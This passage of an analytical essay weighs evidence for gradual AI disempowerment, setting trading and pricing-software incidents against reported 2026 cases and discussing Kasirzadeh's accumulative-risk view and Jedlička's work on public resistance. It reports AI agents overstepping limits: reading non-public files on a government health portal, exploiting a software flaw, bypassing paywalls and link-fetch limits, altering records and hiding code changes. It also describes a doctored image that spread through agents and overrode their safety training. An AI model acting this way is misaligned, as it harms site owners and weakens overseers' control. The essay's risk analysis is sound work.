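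This reply is only partly right. A more capable agent could do more damage deliberately, but it might also cause fewer accidents. If someone asked it to sell the same 75,000 contracts, it might notice that the buyers had disappeared and wait an hour. The reply also doesn't help much with the question of control, because no program in these cases gained control for itself, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

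Another difference is that firms owned the programs and took the gains. If a trading program earns $10 million, its owner decides how to spend it, for example on faster computers or lobbying. A misaligned AI would have to keep something for itself, such as money, computing power or access to other systems, before one success could help it achieve the next.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people can lose influence even if every program has an owner, because competition forces owners to rely more and more on AI. Owners also have a reason to protect software that makes them money. But courts and regulators can punish owners. India's regulator, for example, could demand $570 million from Jane Street, and it would have had more trouble dealing with a program with no owner.

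The incidents were also mostly visible and reversible. Everyone could see share prices collapse in 2010, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades. A capable agent might hide what it was doing or wait until people could no longer stop it. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes case studies in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. Because these were test scenarios, they are evidence that models can do such things but don't show how often models do them in ordinary work.

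Automated influence can also go unnoticed when nobody is concealing it. Ordinary market records didn't show the London speed races, and landlords had used pricing software for more than a decade before renters sued. If automated influence is kept in check by being visible, that check was already unreliable with simple software.

The last difference is that each of the older programs could do only one job, such as trading or setting rents, while a general-purpose model can do both. OpenAI's GPT-4 learned to keep prices high in a simulated market, although nobody had built it to set prices.

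Using one model for many jobs also creates a link between domains that none of the nine cases had. Hammond and colleagues point out that few companies can afford to train the best models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models and share their faults. Suppose a bank, a landlord and a news site all use the same model, and an update makes it too likely to treat a certain kind of false report as true. All three could make bad decisions on the same day, even though nothing had passed between them. Separating the three businesses would not help, but developers could release updates gradually so that the fault showed up in one place first.

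Agents can also pass instructions to each other. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others in which a single doctored image spread through a network of up to a million AI agents and made them ignore their safety training. The number of rounds this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if every affected agent passes the image to one new agent per round, the image reaches a million agents in 20 rounds and two million in 21.

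This is more like a spillover of control than anything in the Flash Crash, where programs affected each other through prices but could not control each other. If the affected agents worked for banks, hospitals and governments, whoever made the image could influence decisions in all three. But the attacker would be human, and defenders who knew about the image could try to block it.

### AI agents on real websites in 2026

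In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed files it had no permission to read on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that it was carrying out a health research task at the time.

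OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what OpenAI's agent did, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident a hack and said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's personal records.

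The disputed detail matters for control. Reading a list of file names gives an agent information it shouldn't have, but being able to write files to a server may let it change what the server does, which would be a small amount of control over a system in another domain.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude:

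- It exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the incidents during cybersecurity tests it reported in July and September.

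Anthropic called Claude's actions in those earlier incidents misaligned but narrow in scope. Claude kept trying to solve the exercise it had been given, and in some cases it tried to stop. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to work with other agents or conceal the evidence.

In one less reassuring test, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, not simulated. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief that nothing was real does not fully explain its behaviour.

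One way to judge whether incidents like these show power spreading is to look at what the agent does with its new access. Suppose a courier finds a front door locked and climbs in through a window to deliver a parcel. He has broken in, but if he puts the parcel down and leaves, he has no more power than before. He would gain power by copying the keys or using the house to break into the one next door. Similarly, an AI agent that was spreading its power would keep its access after the task ended, use it to gain more, or resist attempts to remove it.

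Nothing on Anthropic's list is of this kind, nor is anything OpenAI has acknowledged about the Medicare portal. The agents seem to have overstepped while trying to finish a task, but "mistake" is too mild a word for some of what they did. Claude found a way past limits that people had deliberately set, which the program in the 2010 crash could not have done because it had no way to recognise a restriction. Claude's behaviour weakens the objection that automated systems only follow narrow rules.

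The incidents therefore add a little evidence that AI systems will seek access nobody meant them to have, but almost none that such access grows. Thorstad's point about degree applies here, because getting past one paywall to finish a report is far less extreme than pursuing power in ways that do catastrophic harm to people.

Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The disclosures also led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). So people could still stop the behaviour, at least in the setting where Anthropic found it.

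However, outsiders depended on the companies to tell them about the incidents. OpenAI's agent entered the portal 84 days before the company told Australia's government. If developers don't notice an incident or don't disclose it, the public may never find out, so the known cases could be a small part of the total.

### Whether small harms accumulate

A catastrophe might not need any one agent to gain much power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

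*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) ranks risks by severity. Local harms affect particular people or places, catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential harms do not allow recovery. The harms in all nine cases fall far short of catastrophic. Kasirzadeh argues that enough harms at the bottom of such a scale can lead to an existential one.

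She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading systems destabilise markets by reacting to each other. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse and people riot. People trust each other and their governments too little to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

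Each of these problems might be survivable by itself. The scenario depends on their arriving faster than people can repair the damage. A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, makes this clearer. Suppose each incident does 10 points of damage to a society's ability to cope, and people repair half of all outstanding damage before the next incident. The damage is 10 points after the first incident, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and it levels off at 20. If each incident does damage d and people repair a share r between incidents, the damage levels off at

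d / r.

If people repair only a tenth of the damage each time, the total climbs towards 100 instead of 20. Kasirzadeh expects something like this, because she thinks a society becomes less able to correct itself as harms accumulate.

In trading, by contrast, one incident made the next easier to contain, because US exchanges had better protection against sudden falls after the 2010 crash than before it. Other cases had lasting effects. X's users kept following accounts its algorithm had shown them, and faster trading may have raised some companies' financing costs for years. But nobody has shown that harm in one of these domains worsened harm in another, and without that evidence they are separate problems rather than a single accumulating one.

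Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies everywhere. Carlsmith drew nearly the opposite lesson from the pandemic. Both are right about Covid-19, because its effects spread around the world but governments kept the power to respond.

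She also accepts that accumulating harms are hard to track, and proposes monitoring them across sectors and simulating how they interact. Both would be useful even to people who doubt her scenario, because they could show whether r is falling.

### Public resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out most of the resistance that AI would provoke. He argues that the feedback loops in their scenarios only make things worse, while the public looks on. People have often organised against technology that threatened them. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI.

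Jedlička also thinks people will respond to what they expect from AI as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction of AI catastrophe could have the opposite effect, by frightening people into preventing it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI's development, which may come before very advanced AI exists.

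His criticism is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries, and she asks when corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length whether governments could restrain a misaligned economy, and they expect resistance to fail. But Jedlička is right that neither paper has much on who would resist, or what would happen if they partly succeeded.

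The trading, feed and pricing cases mostly support him and do not fit a scenario in which nobody reacts to automated influence. Renters sued RealPage, and several cities and states then restricted its software. India's regulator barred Jane Street, Romania's highest court cancelled an election, and the FTC sued Amazon.

He stresses mass movements and open conflict, but most of the resistance in these cases came from regulators, judges and the companies themselves. The renters came closest to a movement. They could name a company and point to a monthly bill. German drivers, who may have paid slightly more for fuel, had much less to organise around.

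Resistance did not always work well either. The renters' settlements returned only a small part of what coordination may have cost them, and Romania's response may have done more harm than the TikTok campaign. Jedlička expects AI will also create a bloc of firms and workers who depend on it and defend it. Something similar happened on a small scale in housing, where almost all of RealPage's customers renewed their subscriptions in 2019 and the company later sued to block New York's ban.

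Jedlička concedes that today's protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. He also warns against survivorship bias. People have escaped the worst effects of earlier technologies, but only a society that escaped could look back and find this reassuring. Also, none of those technologies was more intelligent than the people resisting it.

Another reason not to rely on the record is that the renters still had leverage. They could vote, hire lawyers and appear before human judges, and their landlords needed tenants who could pay. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will weaken this kind of leverage, but the software in these cases had not weakened it on a large scale. The responses are therefore good evidence that people push back while they have the means, but they don't show how long people would keep those means in an economy run mostly by AI.
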